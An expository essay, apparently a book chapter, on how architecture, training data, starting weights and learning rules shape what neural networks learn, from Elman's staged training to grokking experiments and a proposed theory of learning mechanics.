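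In *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma tried again with a single hidden layer and no division into steps. They trained the network on a fifth of the dates from 1950 to 1999. With ordinary backpropagation, it got 28.8% of new dates wrong. Adding weight decay brought a single network close to the accuracy of Norris's three. Another method, which did better still, uses a second system to sort the hidden patterns onto a small map during training, and the error signal pulls each pattern towards others with the same answer.

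So Norris's division of the task was not necessary. But the single network succeeded only after Weijters and colleagues changed the learning rule. They also used 25 hidden units with the improved versions of the rule and 12 with ordinary backpropagation, a number they chose in pilot runs. Later work on clock arithmetic makes their success less surprising, since Gromov's hand-built weights for adding modulo a number extend to sums of several numbers.

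Removing the designer's steps also let the network learn its own. Weijters and colleagues trained the same kind of network to classify strings of twelve binary digits by whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s, using 1,000 of the 4,096 possible strings. Nine runs out of ten made about 1% errors on new strings, and the tenth did no better than chance. In a successful network, all the weights leading from any one input had the same sign. Six inputs counted as +1 and six as −1, so the hidden layer computed something like a running total between −6 and 6. This works because counting a 1 as −1 instead of +1 changes the total by 2, which never turns an odd total into an even one. A person would more naturally count the 1s. The researchers looked for a similarly neat method in the date network but did not find one.

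### Starting small

Elman's network for sentences with relative clauses, described earlier, is the standard example of training data helping a network learn. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, reports that the network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. It might correctly match a main verb to a subject many words back, but get the verb form wrong in "the girl chases" within the same sentence. He got the same result with different starting weights, architectures and settings.

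He then divided training into five stages of 10,000 sentences each, with five passes through each stage. In the first stage, no sentence had a relative clause. The proportion with relative clauses then rose by 25 percentage points at each stage, reaching 100% in the fifth. At the end, the network predicted well, even on new sentences. The average cosine between its predictions and the true probabilities was 0.852.

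Adults do not teach children in this way, so Elman tried changing the network instead of the language. In the first stage, he wiped its memory of earlier words after every third or fourth word. He lengthened the interval by one word at each of the next three stages and stopped wiping the memory in the fifth. The first stage now took 12 passes instead of five, but the final result was just as good. A network that can remember only three words learns little from a long sentence, so it learns mainly from the simple material.

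Elman attributed the benefit to how gradient descent works. The network keeps no record of past examples except their effect on the weights, and it can change the weights only in small steps from their current values. From simple sentences it learns to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and all later learning starts from there. This dependence on earlier learning can also do harm. A network trained on "exactly one of two inputs is 1" without the case in which both are 1 learns "at least one is 1", and it typically cannot correct the error when the missing case is added.

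Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the need to start small. They used six versions of a grammar very like Elman's. In the most English-like version, a relative clause had to make sense for the noun it described, so "who barks" could only follow a dog. For each version, they trained 20 networks with simple sentences first and 20 with the full language from the start, then compared the best 16 of each 20. Starting with simple sentences never gave the better result. It was especially harmful with the version closest to Elman's grammar, and the advantage of starting with the full language grew as the clauses became more informative about their nouns.

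Rohde and Plaut argue that these networks learn simple regularities before complicated ones without anyone arranging it. Their settings also differed from Elman's in several ways, including the learning rate and the measure of error. The largest difference was in the starting weights, which Elman drew from between −0.001 and 0.001 and Rohde and Plaut drew from a range a thousand times wider. With weights as small as Elman's, every hidden unit begins with an activation of almost exactly 0.5 whatever the word, so the learning rule has very little variation to use. Rohde and Plaut changed these settings together, so their comparison doesn't show which one was responsible, but it does make it doubtful that the language itself required a small start.

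### Starting weights that help a network learn

Clark was most interested in a much slighter kind of help, which he called minimal rationalism. The idea is to build in the smallest set of biases that will lead the learner to the knowledge it needs in its normal surroundings, rather than build in a large stock of that knowledge. One of his examples is Annette Karmiloff-Smith's suggestion that babies may be born with only a detector for three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. Clark supposes that if faces make up 10% of what the baby sees, they might make up 99% of what passes the detector. A network that receives this filtered input would then come to recognise faces through ordinary learning.

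Starting weights can have a similarly slight influence on what a network learns. Clark pictures training as moving downhill on a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, where height represents error. Some landscapes are simple basins, but the one for the "exactly one" task has hollows where a network can get stuck well above the lowest point. Small random starting weights put the network where it can reach a solution, but they do not contain the solution, and Clark doubts that anyone could describe in English what they do contain.

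This example is weaker than he thought. He defined rationalism as requiring domain-specific information, but "start with small weights" was general advice. Rohde and Plaut's success with large weights suggests that the best range varies from case to case, but a range of weight sizes still hardly counts as knowledge.

Nolfi and Parisi's simulated organisms, in which a teaching network trained a second network to find food, are a better example. The organisms could learn only if the second network started with its inherited weights. Evolution had not stored the solution in those weights, because organisms did very poorly when the experimenters prevented the second network from learning. Evolution had not stored the best solution in the teaching network either. When that network controlled movement directly, organisms ate about 150 fewer items in a lifetime than when it taught the other network.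 In another version, the two networks taught each other. Neither could find food acceptably at birth, but together they learned to do it almost as well as the original pair.

Gradient descent can now do the job that evolution did in that simulation. Meta-learning, the practice on many small tasks that made networks more systematic, can also find good starting weights. In one common method, the network first takes an ordinary step on a task's practice examples:

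adapted weights = starting weights − step size × gradient of the error on the practice examples

The method then changes the starting weights so that the adapted weights make fewer errors on new examples of the same task. Suppose a network has a single weight, the ideal weight is 4 for half the tasks and 6 for the rest, and one step takes the weight halfway to the ideal. A network that starts at 0 is still 2 or 3 away from the ideal after one step. The best start is 5, which isn't ideal for any task but leaves the network only 0.5 away after one step.

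McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network a preference that was first expressed in symbols. They began with a Bayesian prior over artificial languages, which gives higher probability to languages that a few simple operations can describe, such as joining two patterns or nesting one inside another. They drew many languages from the prior and used meta-learning to find starting weights from which a recurrent network could learn each of them from a few examples.

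The resulting network learned new artificial languages from small samples about as well as a Bayesian model that searches explicitly through possible descriptions. A network of the same design with random starting weights needed many more examples. The prepared network could also learn from a large body of speech to children, which is impractical for the Bayesian model, and it predicted that speech slightly better than the randomly initialized network did. The two networks had the same architecture, so the advantage must come from the starting weights, though no part of the prepared network stores the prior as a set of rules.

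### Whether structure and knowledge can be separated

Clark concluded that it is unproductive to ask how much innate knowledge a network has, as opposed to innate structure. A conventional computer stores data separately from its processor, but a network's weights both hold what it has learned and determine how it processes the next input. Different kinds of help can also have the same effect. Norris divided a task by dividing the network, and Elman divided another by presenting the sentences in stages or limiting the network's memory. Clark allowed only that architecture tends to build in more general information than hand-set weights do.

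Convolution, a design for processing images, is a good test of this. Hinton's 256 sensors are arranged in a 16 by 16 square. A convolutional layer slides a small detector, say 5 by 5 sensors, over the image and applies the same 25 weights at each of the 144 places where it fits. An ordinary layer with 144 units, each connected to every sensor, has 36,864 weights. If we copy the 25 weights into the right places for every unit and set each unit's other 231 weights to zero, the two layers compute exactly the same thing. To that extent, Clark is right that it makes no difference whether we call the arrangement structure or knowledge.

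The difference appears when training starts. If an image has a stroke in its top left corner, training on it changes the convolutional layer's 25 shared weights, so the layer gets better at detecting that stroke everywhere. In the ordinary layer, each unit has its own weights, which change separately, so the copies soon differ. Data can therefore overturn the assumption in the ordinary layer's starting weights, but not the one in the convolutional layer, because its weights stay shared throughout training.

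Clark anticipated something like this objection and replied that learning can also add or delete connections, as it does in brains. He is right, but this shows only that different learning procedures can change different things. For any particular artificial network, we can say exactly what training can change. Separating that from what training can't change seems more useful than the distinction Clark rejected, and it also clarifies his favourite cases. Nolfi and Parisi's inherited weights and McCoy and Griffiths's prepared ones are starting points that training goes on to alter. Norris used three networks, and training could not change that number.

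### What a transformer assumes

Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby points are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both usually hold for photographs but hold less well for a printed form, where a tick means something different in each box.

Attention assumes much less about which inputs belong together, because the content of two positions determines how much one draws on the other. But attention by itself is almost insensitive to order. If every position could attend to every other, and nothing marked the positions, the vector for "cats" would be the same in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". In a language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which provides some information about order, but designers usually add explicit information about position as well.

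Networks can encode a token's position in different ways, which suit different tasks. One way is to learn a separate vector for each position, but a network trained on texts of up to 1,000 tokens then has no useful vector for position 1,001. Another is to make attention depend on the distance between two positions, which assumes that "three places back" means much the same thing throughout a text. In column addition, however, the distance between matching digits depends on the length of the numbers. With one token per character, the two final digits are three places apart in "36+59" and four apart in "236+159". A network that has learned to attend three places back for the matching digit will attend to the wrong column when the numbers get longer.

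The way a designer splits text into tokens also affects which methods of addition are easy to learn, even though no linguist or mathematician would count it as a theory of number. If every digit is a token, there are 100 pairs to learn to add, while groups of three digits make a million pairs, though each sum then takes fewer steps. Grouping from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but leaves 567 whole, so the columns don't line up when the two are added. Grouping from the right gives 1 and 234, which keeps them aligned. The sound triples in the past-tense network similarly affected which verbs it treated as alike.

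### Languages that no people speak

It is hard to work out from such parts what a whole transformer will learn easily. Chomsky and others have said that language models learn impossible languages, which no human community could speak, as easily as real ones. If so, a model's success with English would not help explain why human languages are the way they are.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training copies of GPT-2 small from scratch on altered versions of an English collection of about 100 million words. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, and others reversed part or all of each sentence. Another set used a marker to show whether a verb was singular or plural. The marker came directly after the verb in the control language. In the impossible languages it came four words or tokens later, because human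 languages do not seem to have grammatical rules that depend on counting words.

GPT-2 learned the unaltered language more efficiently than the altered ones, and it had the most trouble with the most thorough shuffles. It handled the marker best when the marker came directly after the verb. Interchange interventions indicated that the models had learned broadly similar mechanisms for number agreement whether or not they had to count.

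Only some of these differences are evidence about the learner. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, so randomly shuffling a five-word sentence can add up to 6.9 bits of information that no predictor could anticipate. A fixed, reversible change, such as reading every sentence backwards, adds none, and a perfect predictor would do equally well overall in both directions. Only fixed, reversible changes can show what is hard for a model to learn.

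Tim Hunter objected to the comparison about counting. The impossible rule both counts words and puts the marker further from the verb than the control does. A better control would move the marker a similar distance but place it by grammatical structure, for instance after the whole phrase that follows the verb. Without such a control, the result may only show that GPT-2 prefers related items to be close together. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that both transformers and older recurrent networks had more difficulty with languages in which the last few symbols are less useful for predicting the next one.

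Two studies from 2025 extended the experiment beyond English and came to different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues used 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 small could largely distinguish real languages from their impossible counterparts, but some impossible versions of one language were easier for it than some other real languages. Its prediction scores did not separate word orders that occur in known languages from those that are logically possible but absent, though a test of generalisation did. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues used a wider set of languages and alterations. They found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily, and that no measure they tried separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

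The studies disagree more about what counts as sharing a human bias than about what GPT-2 does. GPT-2 meets the standard if it only needs to have more trouble learning some impossible languages, but not if its preferences must separate possible from impossible languages in the same way human languages do. A weak preference for keeping related words together accounts for most of the results. This preference may well be one reason human languages have the structure they do, but it cannot fully explain which languages are possible.

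### Changing the architecture to remove a delay

Small tasks allow cleaner experiments because researchers already know what the finished network does. Networks are known to do clock arithmetic by placing numbers on circles, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) asks which of the transformer's freedoms delay that solution. In an ordinary transformer, a residual stream vector can carry information in both its length and its direction. To leave only direction, Yildirim rescaled the vector to a length of 1 before every attention and feed-forward part and again after adding each one's output, and limited the size of the answer scores.

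The network trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Yildirim repeated each condition ten times and also tried multiplication and combining two reorderings of a five-item list.

| Task | Ordinary transformer: average passes before it generalised | Runs that did | Fixed-length version: average passes before it generalised | Runs that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 54,160 | 10 of 10 | 2,480 | 10 of 10 |
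| Multiplication | 28,220 | 10 of 10 | 2,200 | 10 of 10 |
| Combining reorderings | 39,900 | 8 of 10 | did not generalise | 0 of 10 |

For addition and multiplication, the fixed-length network's accuracy on training pairs and new pairs rose together, with no separate period of memorising. Keeping only its five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of its accuracy, so it had learned the usual kind of solution sooner. Limiting only the answer scores did not remove the delay between learning the training pairs and getting new pairs right.

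The reorderings are the most informative part of the experiment, because fixing the length should have helped there too if it merely made training more stable. The network learned every training pair but stayed near chance on new ones for 100,000 passes. A constraint that suits circles apparently does not suit whatever structure this task needs. A solution may still exist for such a network, but training did not find it in that time.

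Yildirim then tried a second change, keeping vectors at their ordinary length but forcing attention to give every position equal weight. This also removed the delay for addition, in all ten runs. Yildirim's explanation is that fixed attention makes the network unable to use the order of its inputs, which doesn't affect a sum, and so stops it from memorising particular ordered pairs. The results on reorderings cast doubt on this explanation. Order matters for about 94% of pairs of reorderings, so a network that couldn't use it could get only about 53% of all pairs right. Ordinary transformers with fixed attention got about 99% of new pairs right, so they must have been receiving information about order in some other way, presumably from the position vectors.

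The result is also hard to reconcile with Yildirim's account of why length matters. Yildirim argues that freedom of length lets a network build the pizza method, which Yildirim regards as heavy in memorisation, where a more constrained network would build the clock. But Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in networks whose attention was fixed in this same way, and those are the networks that now generalise without delay. Both interventions work for addition, but it is less certain why.

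### Changing the learning rule but not the algorithm

The learning rule is easier to overlook than the architecture because it is not a visible part of the finished network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture, data and starting weights fixed and changed only how the network learned. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each on addition modulo 31.

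Some learning rules never produced a general solution. One was feedback alignment, which sends the error backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. With it, the network fitted all the training sums but still got almost every new sum wrong after 15,000 passes. Every rule that did generalise led to the same method, based on waves of a few frequencies, but the number of hidden units that carried it out varied widely.

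To measure this, Sager and colleagues took the strength a of each hidden unit's outgoing weights and calculated

effective number of units = (sum of all a)² / (sum of all a²)

The effective number of units is the square of their summed strengths divided by the sum of their squared strengths. Four units of strength 1 give 16/4, or 4, while units with strengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10, or 1.6. With backpropagation and Adam, a widely used way of turning gradients into weight changes, the first hidden layer had an effective number of 154, and about 84 of its 256 units were nearly unused.

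Sager and colleagues suspected that some units fell out of use because they received too little credit, where a unit's credit is the size of the gradient for its incoming weights. The form of weight decay they used also pulls those weights towards zero. If a unit's gradient is ten times its decay, the weights mostly follow the gradient, but if the gradient is half the decay, they mostly shrink. The researchers therefore rescaled the gradients to give every unit the same amount of credit, without changing any gradient's direction. The effective number rose to 254.

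Further experiments supported this explanation. Rescaling the decay but not the gradients had the same effect as equalising the credit. Equalising the credit had almost no effect when the decay was adjusted to keep each unit's ratio between the two unchanged. Rescaling in groups of eight or more units did not help either, because units within a group still received unequal credit. After a network had learned to add, switching it to equal credit spread the work over nearly all its units within a few hundred passes, and it still got over 98% of new sums right.

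The two kinds of network use the same method and give nearly the same answers, but they differ in other ways.

| | Ordinary training | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| New sums correct | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Units one can remove, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Units removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Passes needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

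A new network takes 1,410 passes to learn subtraction, so having learned to add helped only the network with idle units. When Sager and colleagues removed the idle units before training it on subtraction, it took 1,204 passes. Someone who knew only that both networks add by the same method could not have predicted these results. This is a reason to describe how a network carries out its algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.

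Studying a single network cannot show how much of a circuit's size is due to the task and how much to the learning rule. Removing as many units as possible from a network with 2,048 units per layer, while keeping accuracy at 95%, leaves between 33 and 98 units if the network was trained in the ordinary way and between 138 and 229 if it was trained with equal credit. An investigator who studied only one of these networks could show by ablation that the remaining units perform the addition, and might then mistake their number for the size of the circuit that addition requires. To separate the effects of task and learning rule, she would have to train another network with one thing changed. McCracken and colleagues needed the same kind of comparison to discover that an added layer reduces the number of frequencies from all of them to a handful.

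Nobody can retrain a leading language model dozens of times to vary one choice, but researchers can use smaller ones to test whether an effect is confined to arithmetic. When Sager and colleagues trained a language model of 30 million weights with the form of weight decay they had used for addition, 24% of the units in its feed-forward layers ended up nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each unit reduced this to 1.3% and made the model slightly better at predicting text. A common variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient had both effects too, leaving 0.9% nearly unused. Someone who examined only the first model might have concluded that predicting its training text takes about three-quarters of the units.

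## Whether to explain the trained network or the way it was made

Sager and colleagues could explain why so many of their networks' hidden units were idle only by looking at how training had affected them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued more generally that the best explanation we currently have of a network is the recipe that produced it, and that its finished weights may never yield a better one. Kording had earlier worked with Jonas on the microprocessor experiment, in which complete access to a machine was not enough to understand it.

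### The argument from compression

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code sets out the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and students learn to understand it in an ordinary course. Training then produces millions of weights. Even with access to all of them, nobody can use them to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

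Lillicrap and Kording think understanding has required a compact description, at least so far. People who have one can vary it and apply it to new problems, as they do with training recipes. A good enough description of a trained network would let a programmer write the network without training it.

Whether such a description exists depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known short set of rules for judging a position. Even counting only reasonably probable games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, and a fact that excludes half of them leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Lillicrap and Kording expect that after any small number of rules for Go, the remaining rules would still contain a lot of useful information.

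They think that most of what people know about the world is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, and people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. A network that matched human performance would have to store a similar amount of detail. When engineers shrink networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories, they have trouble getting below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody can understand even the smaller versions by reading those numbers.

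So Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which can be described compactly. They likewise advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Some vision researchers already do something similar with artificial networks. They vary the data, architecture and training to see why features of biological vision exist, as Lindsay (2020) describes in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*.

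Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, apply the argument to language models. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers such doubts by arguing that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and that biologists are not discouraged by much harder systems. This is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easier than experiments in biology. It doesn't show that the results will fit into a short description, because Lillicrap and Kording already assume complete access to the network.

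### Where the argument is weaker

The argument from compression sets a minimum on how much a capable network must contain. If a task needs a million unrelated facts, any network that performs it well has to store them, but the way it uses them need not be equally complicated. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia into a page, but one sentence can explain how to find an entry. Similarly, the copying mechanism that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied works for both common and rare words. A trained network may contain both compact principles and incompressible details, although Lillicrap and Kording place the principles in the training recipe and the details in the weights.

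The description may also not need to be compact if people need only a small part of it at a time. An engineer can find the lines responsible for a fault in a large program without remembering every line. Only a tiny fraction of the features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku were active at once, so an explanation of one answer can be fairly short even if an explanation of the whole model can't be. However, the attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts.

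A simplified description can still be useful, and its defenders often cite gases, whose temperature and pressure we can relate without following any single atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a simplified model might help predict something like eye movements, but deny that one could perform a complicated task.

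A simplified explanation of a network probably can't perform the network's task, but it doesn't have to. Knowing that language models favour common answers isn't enough to decode a cipher, yet researchers used this finding to predict correctly which messages GPT-4 would get wrong more often. A stronger objection, from Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that simplification tends to lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A simplified account is therefore much more reliable for predicting a model's typical errors than for ruling out its worst ones.

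The researchers who explained modular addition met Lillicrap and Kording's own standard, since Gromov wrote down working weights without any training. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's argument, because modular addition, like tic-tac-toe, has a short rule. But they also wrote that the methods of 2019 gave nobody a good understanding of networks such as GPT-2, and investigators have since explained parts of much larger models.

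### How well anyone understands the recipe

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, question the premise that people understand training. They note that researchers can have the code, the settings and all the data and still be surprised by what happens. A short rule can have consequences that are hard to foresee, as in this one, which biologists use as a model of how a population changes from one generation to the next:

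new x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.51, ten steps lead to 0.530. Starting from 0.52, they lead to 0.996.

Training can be similarly sensitive. Stein and Raidl cite a case in which networks learned successfully with one spread of random starting weights but not at all with another. In a different experiment, changing one training image too slightly for a person to see reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. They conclude that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove, because a network that wasn't sensitive to its data could not learn from it.

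This is a fair objection to the idea that anyone who can read the code understands training, but it is weaker evidence that training will always be hard to understand. Theorists can already derive in a few lines, for example, that the spread of a layer's starting weights should be inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width.

### One recipe and a hundred networks

Even a well-understood training procedure may not determine which solution a network learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

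Every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy, Min and Linzen then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Some networks had learned to distinguish who did what, while others mostly checked whether the same words appeared in both sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers found the two groups were in separate low regions of the error landscape.

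Networks trained from scratch can vary too. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition with different random seeds fell into two groups, one much better than the other at sums longer than those in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test scores among language models with 1.3 billion weights, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order.

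Other results are more reassuring. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on thousands of combinations of grammatical test and training condition. The best and worst seeds differed by only 0.061 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four small models had strikingly similar large-scale internal organisation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models' predictions grow more alike early in training, then diverge, then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did.

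A training recipe may therefore determine more of the outcome as models grow. But Fehlauer and colleagues measured average agreement, and the hundred BERTs also agreed on ordinary sentences, showing differences only on sentences chosen to separate two strategies.

A defender of the recipe could include the random seed in it. The code would then determine every weight, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But nobody could tell from the seed whether the network would attend to who visited whom. To find out, the defender would have to run the training and examine the result, which the recipe was supposed to make unnecessary.

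### Using training to explain the finished network

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, wants investigators to study a network's history as well as its internals. She compares them to biologists, who need evolution to explain why an animal has a useless tailbone. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of image networks with units that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these units from forming during training, the networks performed better, even though the units look essential in a trained network.

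Ablating a cat unit after training might not reveal this, because by then the rest of the network has developed around it. Saphra also recommends checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly supports appear at about the same time. One kind of language model began to improve at difficult points of grammar immediately after a certain internal structure formed.

Saphra's earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, describes a case where the training history ruled out a simpler explanation. Her colleagues had found that repeated training runs ended in distinct clusters that generalised differently. The networks in one cluster might just have been learning more slowly, and would have joined the other cluster with more training. The researchers examined copies saved during training and found that some runs did move to the better cluster, but others became more firmly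 settled in their own. Saphra accepts that some questions need only the finished network, and that causal claims still require interventions.

### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious plan for explaining training. They want to derive important facts about training, hidden representations, final weights and performance from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. They call the theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that study motion. Like the theory of gases, it would mostly predict averages over many weights or examples and ignore individual ones. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, since researchers can observe every part of training.

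They point to five kinds of progress. One is a set of simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the right answer is s times the input. If both weights start out equal and small, their product, a, grows at the rate

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is tiny, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. If a starts at 0.01, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 by time 0.75, but takes until time 2.30 to half learn one of strength 1. Under suitable conditions, a large network without activation functions splits into many independent copies of this equation, so it learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, as Rohde and Plaut argued.

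The second kind of progress comes from imagining infinitely wide layers. This work shows that the size of a network's output at the start of training strongly affects how much its weights change. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units' weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. An investigator who examined the hidden units in the latter case would learn mostly about their random starting weights.

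The third kind is a collection of simple laws found by experiment. One concerns how sharply the error curves around the current weights. On a bowl-shaped error surface with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies a weight's distance from the bottom by

1 − learning rate × λ

In gradient descent on a quadratic loss, each step multiplies a weight's distance from the minimum by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weight gets further away with every step. The boundary is at a curvature of 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 in this example. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about this boundary and stays there.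 Theorists can now explain fairly well why it stays, but not why it rises in realistic networks. Similarly, scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, its data and the computation used, predict the error of larger models well, but theorists cannot reliably work out the laws' exponents in advance.

Simon and colleagues' evidence also includes rules for choosing training settings. One such rule, called μP, lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a much wider one. Lastly, they cite the finding that networks with different designs often learn similar representations, though how similar they seem depends on the measure.

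In *Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic objects that most of this work explains facts that experimenters already knew. The sceptic accepts μP as the main practical success, but thinks people could have found it by trial and error or with a simple model. Predicting the exponents of scaling laws would be a better test. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the area explains that a single exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the learning rule together, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably have the right concepts.

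### What it could offer investigators

Simon and colleagues do not want learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that particular parts of a network have particular functions, that few features matter for any one input, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when each assumption should hold. This would be especially useful for judging the features that sparse autoencoders find.

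The theory might also explain why a mechanism forms, as Morwani and colleagues' proof about margins did for the waves in modular addition. Simon and colleagues hope for more exchanges of this kind. They ask, for example, whether training minimises some measure of complexity, and whether that would produce sparse features and circuits.

The sceptic on LessWrong points out that we cannot hope to use learning mechanics to find the algorithm inside any particular network. We therefore could not use it to identify which of the hundred BERTs had learned to ignore word order, although it might one day let us predict what proportion would.

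### A theory of the learner

Learning mechanics and a competence theory would both let a theorist make predictions before examining a network's internals. But a competence theory describes the task, while learning mechanics describes the learner. The rules of addition are the same for a child, a cash register and a transformer, and they do not change if the learning rate doubles. The equations of learning mechanics would apply equally to a network trained on ordinary sums, clock arithmetic or random answers.

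The task still enters these equations through the data. In the simple example above, someone has to supply s. For language, that would require a mathematical description of the structure in human writing, and Simon and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. A grammar might supply part of that description, so Chomsky's kind of theory could help explain training even if no trained network contains the grammar's rules.

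Simon and colleagues loosely compare their physics, biology and psychology of networks to Marr's three levels, with learning mechanics at the bottom. The comparison is imperfect because Marr's levels all describe a machine that already works, not how it was built. Learning mechanics is closer to what Clark wanted from cognitive science, which was an account of where representations come from.
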